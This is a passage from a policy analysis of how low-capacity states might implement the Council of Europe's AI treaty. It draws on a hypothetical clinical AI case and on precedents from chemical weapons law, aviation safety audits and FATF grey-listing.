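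The EU's highest court addressed a related problem in 2024, when it held that certain European standards formed part of EU law and that the public interest required the European Commission to give access to them. A poor state could avoid the problem by negotiating a national licence before its law refers to a standard. It could also write the essential duties into a regulation that is free to read, and treat the standard as one way to meet them. ITU's standards and the risk framework from NIST in the United States are free to download, which may make them better starting points for a small ministry.

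Poor states also have few experts to send to the committees that write standards. If the imagined country's law automatically adopts the latest edition of a standard, a committee on which the country has no delegate can change that law. Referring to one fixed edition avoids this, but the law will go out of date.

### Working one obligation through the imagined country's law

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should take account of a system's intended use and how severe and likely the harm is. According to the explanatory report, Council of Europe (2024), states may choose to write risk categories into law, ask organisations to assess their own systems, or confine detailed assessment to certain kinds of system.

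The health ministry chooses the nurses' AI assistant as its test case. Its lawyers compare Article 16 with existing law.

| What Article 16 asks for | What the country already has | What the lawyers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of risks in context | Purchasing rules that cover price and delivery | A regulation requiring an assessment before a public hospital buys a clinical AI system |
| The views of affected people, where appropriate | A patients' council | A duty in the same regulation to consult it |
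| Monitoring of risks and harm | Compulsory reports of side effects from medicines | An amendment extending the duty to suppliers of clinical software |
| Documentation | A public records law | A standard form |
| Testing before first use and after major changes, where appropriate | Contracts that prevent independent testing | A new contract clause and a legal right to test |
| Consideration of a ban or suspension for incompatible uses | A power to withdraw medicines | A similar power over clinical software |

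The lawyers therefore need one amendment to the medicines act, one regulation under the purchasing law, and new contract terms, but not a general AI statute. Each hospital could adopt the contract terms first, when it renews its agreement, without waiting for parliament to pass the amendment.

The ministry then has to decide whether to cover private clinics. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will use its AI Act. A wrong dose is as risky for a private patient as for a public one, so the imagined country has a good reason to cover both. But its inspectors may be able to inspect only the public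 hospitals in the first year.

Article 26 requires an overseer that is independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. A new AI authority would have to compete with the university and two banks for a few dozen specialists. The medicines agency already inspects hospitals and investigates errors, so adding two AI posts there would be cheaper. But the agency would know little about AI in policing or schools, so the ministries responsible for those areas would need their own arrangements.

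#### Assessing the nurses' assistant with HUDERIA

The ministry could use HUDERIA, a free method for assessing AI systems' risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements: analyzing the system's context, consulting people it may affect, assessing the risks in detail, and planning how to reduce them. Users may change the order or leave parts out.

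The context analysis begins with the system's purpose, users and data. The assessors then look for conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor data in the national language or a lack of training for nurses. They list the people who could be harmed and judge each possible harm on four variables: how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is.

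Suppose nurses ask the assistant 200,000 questions a year, 150,000 in the official language and 50,000 in a minority language. Testers find dangerous errors in 1 answer per 1,000 in the official language and 10 per 1,000 in the minority language. The assistant would then give 150 dangerous answers in the official language and 500 in the minority language, so a quarter of the questions would produce 77% of the dangerous answers. If nurses caught 90% of these errors, 65 would still reach patients, and some would cause permanent injuries.

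HUDERIA also includes "zero questions" about whether to use the system at all. The ministry should ask whether a telephone line to a senior nurse would work better, and whether it has the staff to deal with the risks. It might allow the assistant in the official language and keep the telephone line for the other language until a new version passes the tests. A low-risk system, such as one that books meeting rooms, could skip most of the process.

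The method has some weaknesses as a basis for law. Users decide how to combine the four variables, so two hospitals could reach different conclusions about the same product. The method also recommends a team with both technical and non-technical expertise, which a district hospital won't have. The ministry could deal with both problems by assessing each product once for the whole country and letting hospitals add only what differs locally.

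HUDERIA is also voluntary, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as a guide to interpreting the treaty, so a government that follows it cannot assume it has met Article 16. While the method was still being planned, ECNL and Data & Society, two non-profit organisations, warned that it would take a lot of work to develop and test. When the Council of Europe published the combined text in April 2026, the tools for consulting affected people and allocating responsibilities were still to come. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025) records the launch of an academy and an online platform to help people use it.

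### What happened with chemical weapons laws

This work can take decades, judging by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII requires each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies through its own law. The treaty took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it, still reviews draft laws, trains officials and reports each year on progress.

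When the treaty's members agreed an action plan in October 2003, about a third of them said their laws covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an article on a blog about chemical warfare. Two years after that agreement, an OPCW report counted 65 states that had received visits, courses or workshops on their own territory. It found significant results, but a sizeable number of states still had work to do.

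In 2013, the members replaced the criteria, which they considered obsolete. The new minimum for states without chemical weapons or declarable chemical plants covers definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, offences by citizens abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and its predecessors, OPCW (2021), OPCW (2022) and OPCW (2024).

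| Year | States with some implementing law | States whose law covers the whole minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 |
| 2022 | 158 | 122 |
| 2024 | 164 | 128 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 |

By 2025, 67% of the 193 parties had the full minimum. Progress seems to have sped up, as the total rose by 11 states in the eight years to 2021 and by 12 in the next four. At the faster rate, the remaining 63 states would need another 21 years, and they are probably the harder cases.

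Some of the speed-up may come from better reporting. States assess themselves, and 136 answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025, up from 53 in 2015. The OPCW also corrects errors it finds. The number of states reporting a control regime for initial declarations by industrial facilities fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. The earlier figure was probably too high, since 18 states are unlikely to have repealed their rules.

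The table doesn't show how many states would have passed these laws without help. States that ask for help may be keener than others to legislate, or may start further behind. A better test would compare similar states that received help at different times.

#### Drafts that never become law

Of the 27 states with no reported law in 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft. Some expected to send it to parliament soon, but others said it had been stuck for years. Another model law would help states write a draft, which most of these countries have already done.

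The OPCW has also tried to help with the politics. In the year to July 2025, it arranged a visit for four decision-makers from one state, who learned why the law mattered and got advice on arguing for their bill. It also held a regional conference for states with unfinished drafts. These steps are sensible, but foreign officials can't secure the votes to pass a bill in another country's parliament. Only 9 of the 27 states answered the OPCW's request for information that year, so it may not know where many of the drafts have stalled.

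Naming an authority was much easier. All parties except Somalia had done so by 2025, although a third of the parties still lacked the full minimum in law. An AI body that counted regulators could therefore report near-complete success even if many of them had few legal powers.

#### Laws that go out of date

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in 2019 to change its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 states (43%) had put it into domestic law or had laws that updated automatically. Another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. In Africa, 13 states had made the change or didn't need to, and 38 still needed to make it or had not reported.

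How a country had written its law made a difference. Some had copied the treaty's list of chemicals into a statute, others had put it in regulations, and others referred directly to the treaty. A direct reference can bring changes to the list into domestic law without a new vote, if the constitution allows it. AI rules will need updating more often than lists of chemicals do, so the imagined country's drafters should put test methods and risk categories in the regulation, which the minister can amend in a few weeks, rather than in the medicines act.

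Even finding the existing law can be difficult. Several states told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their own laws on the subject because ministries did not tell the national authority about changes. Staff turnover and poor records made this worse. A shared file of relevant laws, with a named official to update it, may be one of the cheapest things an outside adviser can leave behind.

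### Weapons controls and cybercrime

The UN Security Council took a more forceful approach in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The resolution binds states without requiring them to ratify it. A committee records each country's measures in a table and passes requests for help to governments and organisations that might provide it.

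The committee's reviews show that the last states were slow to act, as in the chemical weapons figures. By 2008, 155 states had sent a first report on what they had done. By 2016, 12 years after the resolution, 176 had reported and 17 still had not. Although the resolution legally bound every state, some evidently lacked the staff or the motive to reply.

The committee's assistance work has a different weakness, which is that it mostly matches requests with offers and does not run a large programme of its own. Donors do not have to respond, and a vague request may attract no offer. An AI body that relied on matching would probably have the same problem unless it also had staff to help ministries describe what they needed.

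The Council of Europe combines a cybercrime treaty with practical training. Its 2001 Budapest Convention requires parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer system, and to give investigators powers to obtain electronic evidence. Since 2014, the organisation has run its assistance from an office in Bucharest, with much of the money coming from the EU. It advises on legislation, trains police, prosecutors and judges, and teaches local people to run the courses.

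According to Council of Europe surveys, about a third of the world's states had criminal offences broadly in line with the convention in early 2013, and more than half did by early 2020. Fewer had the matching investigative powers. The trend is encouraging, but countries had other reasons to act, including a rapid rise in online fraud. The Council also measured laws against its own treaty, so the surveys don't show whether another approach would have worked better.

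None of these figures measures how often anyone used the laws. To find out, an evaluator would count investigations, requests for electronic evidence, convictions and successful appeals. More use is not always better, however. Nigerian police have used the cyberstalking offence in the country's 2015 Cybercrimes Act to arrest journalists, and West Africa's regional court ruled in 2022 that the offence violated freedom of expression. The Budapest Convention does not require such an offence. An adviser who helps with the useful parts of a bill should also read the rest and be prepared to withdraw if the government insists on a clause like this one.

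For AI laws, the equivalent records would include error reports received, products tested, contracts changed and decisions reversed. The imagined country could collect these from its first year at little cost. If the medicines agency receives no error reports from 100 hospitals in 12 months, hospital staff are almost certainly not following the law.

### Reform on paper

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study government reform in developing countries, have a general explanation for laws that go unused. In *Building State Capability* (2017), they argue that governments can win money and approval by adopting the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere. They call this reform on paper "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones.

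This can happen even when everyone is honest. A donor needs evidence of progress before the project ends, and a new law is easy to publicize and count. Passing one also gets the minister the next payment and the consultant another contract. Improving an inspectorate might take ten years and produce nothing worth announcing, so it gets less support.

Andrews compared the public finance systems of 31 African countries in a 2010 study, *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* He found that countries were better at making budgets than carrying them out, and that practice lagged behind new laws and procedures. Systems also worked better where only a few people had to change what they did. For example, a finance ministry could rewrite a budget document by itself, but hundreds of offices had to follow the budget.

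This pattern could come from incentives to reform on paper or, more simply, from the fact that writing a procedure is easier than following one. An honest reformer would normally start with the writing too. The gap between text and practice is stronger evidence of mimicry if it lasts for years while donors keep paying for new texts. The stalled chemical weapons drafts don't fit the theory very well, since these governments haven't adopted the laws even on paper.

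*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that shows how a rule can lose its effect even when officials enforce it at first. A local charity monitored government nurses with time-stamping machines, and the health administration promised to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance rose sharply. But officials then excused more and more absences, and after about 16 months the monitored nurses were no more likely to be at work than unmonitored nurses.

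An evaluator who visited after three months would have called the programme a success, so anyone assessing the imagined country's error-reporting law should return after two or three years and look closely at exemptions.

#### Starting with a local problem

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose an approach they call problem-driven iterative adaptation, which begins with a problem that people in the country already want to solve. A local team breaks the problem into smaller causes, tries a modest fix, looks at the result, and adjusts. Senior officials protect the team while it experiments, and wider groups then spread what worked.

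In the imagined country, the health ministry could begin with five hospitals and a one-page form for reporting wrong answers from the AI assistant. After a month, it might find that nurses report nothing because they fear blame, and could then make the reports anonymous. If suppliers ignored the reports, the ministry would know that it needed a legal duty to respond, with a deadline and a fine. The drafters would write the law only after the practice had worked in those hospitals.

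The evidence for this approach is weaker than the evidence for the problem it addresses. Much of it comes from case studies, and teams that volunteer for such work may be unusually capable. The approach also relies on experimentation, which is suitable for improving a hospital form but not for deciding whether to allow a model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent.

A law that nobody uses today may also help someone later. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improved conditions most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. People there had a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success in court or in politics. A patient's lawyer could similarly use a neglected AI law years after its adoption. This works only if the law gives patients a right that a court can enforce, so drafters should include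 one even if the regulator is weak.

### Whose interests the adviser serves

Legal advice can also push a country towards rules that suit the adviser. The best-known evidence comes from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and trade marks but leaves governments some choices, such as whether to let a local company make a patented medicine without the owner's consent under certain conditions.

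In *The Implementation Game* (2009), Carolyn Deere found that many developing countries adopted stricter rules than the TRIPS agreement required, or adopted them before they had to. The clearest case was a group of mostly French-speaking African countries that share an intellectual property office, OAPI. Twelve of its 16 members at the time were among the world's least developed countries and had until at least 2006 to comply. But the group's revised common agreement took effect in 2002 and gave up some of the freedom that TRIPS allowed.

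Deere attributes this partly to advice from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that helped with the revision. WIPO earns most of its income from fees for international patent and trade mark services, and its staff tended to see stronger protection as good for development. OAPI also depended on fees and had close ties to WIPO. Health and trade ministries, which might have argued for cheaper medicines, had less influence.

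But advice was only one of the causes. Rich countries also pushed for stronger patents through trade agreements and threats of sanctions, and some governments believed that stronger patents would attract investment. Countries with more expertise and better coordination between ministries, such as Brazil and India, made more use of their freedom. This suggests that a government's best protection is its own ability to question advice, which is weakest in the countries that need advice most.

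The same problem could easily arise with AI. A government with large AI companies may recommend light rules that keep a market open to those companies. A company may offer free help drafting a law and leave liability out of it. The EU has a reason to recommend its own AI Act, since European companies would benefit if other markets had the same rules.

The EU's treatment of the Framework Convention shows how implementing the treaty and adopting the AI Act can become a single task. A proposed EU decision, published by EU Monitor, would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. That is reasonable for the EU, which already had these laws. Seven of the treaty's other signatories, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and will have to adopt the AI Act if they join, so their advisers can sensibly combine the two as well. An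 adviser who did the same in the imagined country would be recommending a long and costly regulation when the treaty requires much less.

#### What model laws save and what they cost

The main defence of outside texts is that drafters are scarce. If a country has five drafters and 40 bills to write each year, each drafter has about six weeks per bill. A good model law can save several of those weeks, and it draws on the experience of countries that have already made mistakes. Similar laws also make it easier for neighbouring regulators to share evidence and for a supplier to sell the same product in several small markets.

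A law of foreign origin can still work well. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2003) compared legal systems in 49 countries and found that the way a country had received foreign law mattered more than which legal family the law came from. Legal institutions worked better where people had adapted the imported law or already knew its basic principles. Much of this law arrived through colonial rule, so the comparison with AI laws that states adopt voluntarily is loose, but the finding supports spending the saved weeks on adaptation.

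A checklist that awards marks for matching words can discourage states from adapting a model law, because copying it would be the easiest way to score well. The OPCW found that some states could not put all the treaty's definitions into their laws, because they placed the offences in a general criminal code or drafted in a different style. It asked these states how their courts understood the terms before it judged their laws. An AI body should make the same allowance for differences between legal systems.

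A useful model law would mark each clause as required by the norm, permitted by it, or added by the adviser. For each main choice, it would give at least two options and estimate the staff and money each would need. The adviser should disclose who paid for the work, and the government should ask someone with different interests to review the draft.

In the imagined country, the duty to consult patients would be labelled "required where appropriate", and coverage of private clinics would come with both the Norwegian and the Ukrainian options. A rule that only certified suppliers may sell to hospitals would be labelled "added". The health minister might still want that rule, but would know to ask whether any local company could afford the certificate.

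## Checking implementation and applying pressure

Suppose the imagined country adopts its regulation on clinical AI, and a year later no public hospital has carried out an assessment. The medicines agency may have no trained inspectors, or the hospitals may have persuaded the minister not to enforce the regulation. More training would help in the first case but change little in the second. Someone has to find out which explanation is right, and the ministry may not be the most reliable source.

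This is one reason international organisations often combine help with review. A review shows what help a country needs. If a bad result is embarrassing or expensive, the review also gives the government a reason to use that help. Aviation and finance have worked this way for more than 25 years.

### How the aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for flying and since 1999 has audited how well governments enforce them. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the auditors examine the laws, staff and other resources that a government uses to supervise airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves.

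From 2022 to 2024, the auditors worked from a list of 790 "protocol questions". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* groups these under eight "critical elements". Five cover what a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three cover how the state uses these to license, carry out regular surveillance, and resolve safety problems.

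The auditors mark each question as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. For example, questions about aircraft design don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft. The overall score is called effective implementation:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

In the invented example below, 730 questions apply to a country, and 250 of them concern licensing, surveillance and resolving problems. After its first audit, the country corrects 73 faults in its laws and written procedures.

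| | First audit | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the system (480 questions) | 338 satisfactory (70%) | 411 satisfactory (86%) |
| Using it (250 questions) | 100 satisfactory (40%) | 100 satisfactory (40%) |
| Overall (730 questions) | 438 satisfactory (60%) | 511 satisfactory (70%) |

The overall score rises by ten points even though the country inspects no more aircraft than before. ICAO guards against this by calculating a separate score for the last three elements and another for the questions that matter most for safety.

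Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which shows the government and any donor exactly what is missing. To close the finding, the state must correct every fault listed and ICAO must verify the evidence. ICAO can check a new law or procedure from its headquarters, but it has to send a team to see whether inspections really take place. It made 15 of these follow-up visits in the three years to 2024. A state that cannot afford enough inspectors may delegate the work to a regional organisation, but it remains responsible for the result.

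Such a system needs funding every year. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the agency's regular budget did not cover maintenance of the audit software. Maintenance was funded partly from one-off surpluses.

### What the audits have achieved

The average score of the 159 states audited under the current system rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
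|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authority and its functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The first five elements improved by 9.6 points on average, and the last three by only 3.7. The contrast is sharpest in western and central Africa, where states scored 83% for aviation law in 2024 but 36% for resolving safety problems. Some of this difference may be because states reformed only on paper, but inspectors also take years to train.

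When ICAO compared repeat audits, states' scores had risen in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fallen in 39, by 15 points on average. ICAO sees this as a positive effect of the audits, but 44% of the scores fell. One possible reason is that states don't keep up with new standards. Among states that had adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere, 35% had no full process for updating them when ICAO's rules changed. The imagined country would also have trouble keeping a borrowed AI law up to date.

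It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 applied to today's traffic. The actual number is well below the expected one, but the difference also reflects everything else that improved after 1999, including aircraft technology. ICAO itself credits the audits only alongside these other causes.

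A better test would follow similar countries over time and check whether those whose scores rose had fewer accidents afterwards. This would need a lot of data because fatal accidents are rare. If they happened once in five million flights, a country with 100,000 flights a year would have one every 50 years on average. Dangerous answers from an AI assistant for nurses are far more frequent, so researchers could test an AI audit against outcomes much sooner.

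### Pressure from other countries' regulators

ICAO's audits also put some public pressure on governments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), every member state had agreed by mid-2008 to let ICAO publish the results of its audit, although each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart. ICAO keeps its separate audits of aviation security confidential, presumably because they could show an attacker where to strike. An AI body would similarly have to keep the details of vulnerable systems confidential when publishing a regulator's weaknesses.

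Stronger pressure comes from countries that control access to valuable routes. The American aviation regulator independently assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines can generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The European Union can ban all the airlines that a country supervises, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007. It lifted the last of those bans in 2018.

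India's case suggests how this pressure can work. In January 2014, the Indian cabinet approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors, but the American regulator still downgraded India's rating later that month. India regained it in April 2015. The government clearly had the money for inspectors, and the prospect of losing routes probably helped persuade it to hire them.

### Separate ratings for laws and results

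The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It had 39 members in 2022, but nine regional bodies apply the same standards, so more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Most of these governments are not FATF members and had little say in writing the rules.

In a "mutual evaluation", a form of peer review, experts from several governments study a country's laws and visit its officials. They give 40 ratings for technical compliance, which means having the required laws and institutions, and 11 for effectiveness, which means achieving results such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits. FATF (2022) published average results for the 120 countries and territories it had evaluated since 2013.

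| | Good ratings for technical compliance | Good ratings for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because FATF had updated the technical ratings as countries passed new laws, while the effectiveness ratings still dated from the original evaluations. On the recommendation about assessing risks, for instance, the share of countries with a good technical rating rose from 51% at evaluation to 75% after follow-up. Some of those countries had probably become more effective too.

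Timing cannot explain the whole gap, though. About half the countries had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. Only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. If FATF had given each country a single rating, these failures would have been much easier to miss.

Expecting an evaluation seems to prompt countries to get work done. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed a national risk assessment in the year before the evaluators arrived. But a country that finishes its assessment a few months before the visit has had little time to act on it.

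FATF's fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and puts more weight on effectiveness. It should show whether governments can improve practice as quickly as they changed their laws.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

Weak results can lead to a closer review and then to a public listing. Any one of these results is enough to start the review:

- 20 or more poor ratings for technical compliance;
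- poor ratings on three or more of six essential recommendations, such as making terrorist financing a crime;
- a low or moderate rating on at least nine of the 11 effectiveness outcomes, including at least two low ratings;
- a low rating on at least six of the 11.

The third test catches many countries. If 14% of effectiveness ratings for FATF non-members are good, the average non-member has low or moderate ratings on 9.5 of the 11 outcomes. FATF therefore needs other criteria to choose between them, and one is whether a country's money supply exceeds $5 billion. FATF also gives countries time to show progress before listing them.

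FATF puts most of the countries it lists on what is known as the grey list. These governments have agreed to a plan for fixing their faults, and FATF removes them once they have carried out all or nearly all of it. By 2022 it had publicly identified over 80 countries and territories, and more than 60 had since left the process. For countries on a second list, usually called the blacklist, FATF calls on other states to take extra precautions or countermeasures.

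On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the blacklist (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Côte d'Ivoire had spent two years on the grey list (The Rio Times, *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on it with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

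### How listing speeds up law-making

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks put pressure on the countries FATF grey-lists, even though FATF cannot fine anyone and a grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions on payments. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, so banks need a simple way to tell which countries are risky, and FATF's list provides one. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive. The country's own banks then take the unusual step of asking their government for stricter rules.

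In a talk about her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse compared how quickly countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. Almost all listed countries had one within 60 months, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law.

FATF listed these countries because they had the weakest laws, so they had more to add and had been told precisely what was missing. Many also received outside help, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of that help. But one would normally expect countries with weak laws to move last, and these overtook Germany and Brazil, which had more resources and were not on the list. The listing almost certainly made a large difference to these countries' laws.

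The laws' effect on crime is less clear. Morse says that terrorist attacks tended to become fewer and less deadly after a country adopted a comprehensive law, but that this does not prove the law was the cause. A government worried about terrorism would probably have taken other measures at the same time. There are no good data on how much money criminals launder.

### What listing costs

Researchers disagree about how much money a country loses when FATF grey-lists it. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. The inflows dropped sharply and then recovered.

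*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. A smaller figure makes sense because the study tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40–70% of it reversed when a country left the list.

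Both studies measure flows against quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, flows would fall by $760 million under the IMF paper's estimate and by $130–260 million under the 2026 estimate. Either fall would worry a finance minister, but the larger one could cause a crisis.

Other research finds little or no effect. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) calls the evidence for financial harm mixed at best. Later statistical tests found no link between listing and four kinds of financial flow, perhaps because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers. One of those lists is the EU's, for which the European Commission identifies high-risk countries itself (*Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*).

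If the sceptics are right, governments have been rewriting their laws to avoid a loss that mostly does not happen. The list would still work as long as ministers and bankers believed that being on it caused losses. An AI body could not count on that belief, because it would have no record of causing losses.

The harm to some small and poor states is easier to see. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their international banking links for a time. Banks left for several reasons, including new capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis, so FATF's list is only partly to blame. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) also links international financial regulation to lower exports from weaker economies, whose companies found it harder to get trade finance.

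Pressure may reduce the help a country receives. Research that Lagarda and Verastegui review found that official aid and multilateral lending fell after grey-listing. But the tests that found no effect on private flows also found none on World Bank assistance, so this result is uncertain. If aid and lending do fall, a listed government has to hire more investigators with less outside funding.

Charities have also had trouble with cautious banks. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had problems such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. The network represents non-profit organisations and campaigns on this issue, and the survey covered all anti-terrorism rules, not just listing. But FATF accepted that there was a problem, and in 2023 it revised its recommendation on charities to discourage excessive restrictions.

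Banks pay for staff and software to check customers. Morse cites estimates of $31–32 billion for financial institutions in the United States and Canada, but this covers the whole system of checks, most of which would exist without a grey list.

These costs fall mostly on countries with little influence over the rules. In 2025, Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three listed places in the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Two have since left the list. The United States has never been on it, although its laws on trusts and property have helped people hide money there.

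### Why states break the rules

Whether an AI body needs this kind of pressure depends on why governments fail to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly intend to keep their agreements, since they negotiated them and rarely sign what they dislike. Chayes and Chayes attributed most failures to unclear rules, a lack of capacity, and the time large changes take. They therefore recommended clearer rules, open reporting and help, and thought sanctions were usually too costly to be useful.

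George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance was high, but argued that many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it requires a large change from what states would do without it. Deep agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

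A simple formula shows where the two sides differ. A government that is able to comply will do so if

*B* + *pL* > *C*

where *B* is its own benefit from complying, *C* is the cost, *p* is the chance that others will detect a violation and respond, and *L* is what it would lose if they did. For Chayes and Chayes, *B* is usually larger than *C*, and the main difficulty is being able to comply at all. For Downs and colleagues, *C* grows as agreements become deeper, so *pL* has to grow too.

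Two hypothetical AI rules show the difference. A law requiring hospitals to report AI errors costs the government $1 million a year and saves it $3 million in treatment, so the government needs only staff and advice to implement it. A rule that delays a frontier model for three months of testing costs the developer's home country $2 billion and brings it $500 million in benefits. If the chance of detection is 50%, that country's government will comply only if it would lose more than $3 billion if caught.

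Researchers could test both theories. If Chayes and Chayes are right, violations of AI rules will be most common in poor countries and where the wording is vague, and they will decline when states receive help. If Downs and colleagues are right, nearly every government will quickly publish a strategy and name a contact point, but capable governments will break or weaken any rule that slows their leading companies.

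The aviation and finance records give each side some support. Low scores for aviation staff and inspections in poor regions suggest a lack of capacity. But FATF's members, which include many of the world's richest countries, got good effectiveness ratings only 43% of the time. Listed countries also took only a few years to pass laws they had neglected for much longer, so many of them had been able to legislate all along.

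Pressure seems to work best on steps a government can take quickly, such as passing a law. Hiring and training people takes longer, and threats do not speed it up much. Offering specific help with a deadline is a practical way to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to comply. A ministry that accepts two trained inspectors and uses them had a capacity problem, while one that never gives them an office probably had another reason for not complying.

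### What an AI review would examine

Ho and colleagues name ICAO and FATF among the precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. If the organisation followed ICAO's example, its reviewers would examine how governments supervise AI and leave testing individual models to others. In the imagined country, the reviewers might ask these questions about clinical AI.

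| Element | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Must suppliers report dangerous errors? | The medicines act |
| Authority | Does the medicines agency have a permanent budget for its two AI posts? | The national budget |
| Staff | Can its inspectors test a clinical AI system? | Interviews and a practical exercise |
| Approval | Did hospitals assess their systems before buying them? | A sample of contracts |
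| Surveillance | Did the agency make the inspections it had planned? | Inspection reports |
| Resolving problems | Did suppliers correct reported errors on time? | Error reports and repeat tests |

The reviewers could answer the first two questions from abroad but would need to visit to answer most of the others. They should then rate results separately, as FATF does. For example, they could repeat the test of the nurses' assistant and check whether dangerous answers in the minority language had fallen below 10 per 1,000.

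Under the rule about questions that do not apply, reviewers would not ask whether the imagined country's regulator can stop a training run, because the country trains no frontier models. They would ask the American and Chinese governments, and they should report those answers separately, because a government could fail all ten questions on frontier models and lose only two or three percentage points in an average over several hundred questions.

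The body could encourage candour by keeping a first review confidential for about a year while the government used the findings to ask for help. It could then publish the ratings and list what the government had corrected.

### Substitutes for airspace and banking

ICAO and FATF benefit from pressure that others apply, because airlines need access to foreign airports and banks need access to foreign banks. An AI body would need a comparable kind of access that governments or companies could grant or withhold.

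| What others could withhold | Who could do it | Whom it would affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a market | Large buyers, such as the EU | Developers that sell abroad | The buyers lose the product too |
| Computing power | States that control advanced chips | States and companies that import them | It has little hold over the states that control the chips |
| Access to models | Developers and their governments | Countries without frontier models | Open-weight models offer a substitute |

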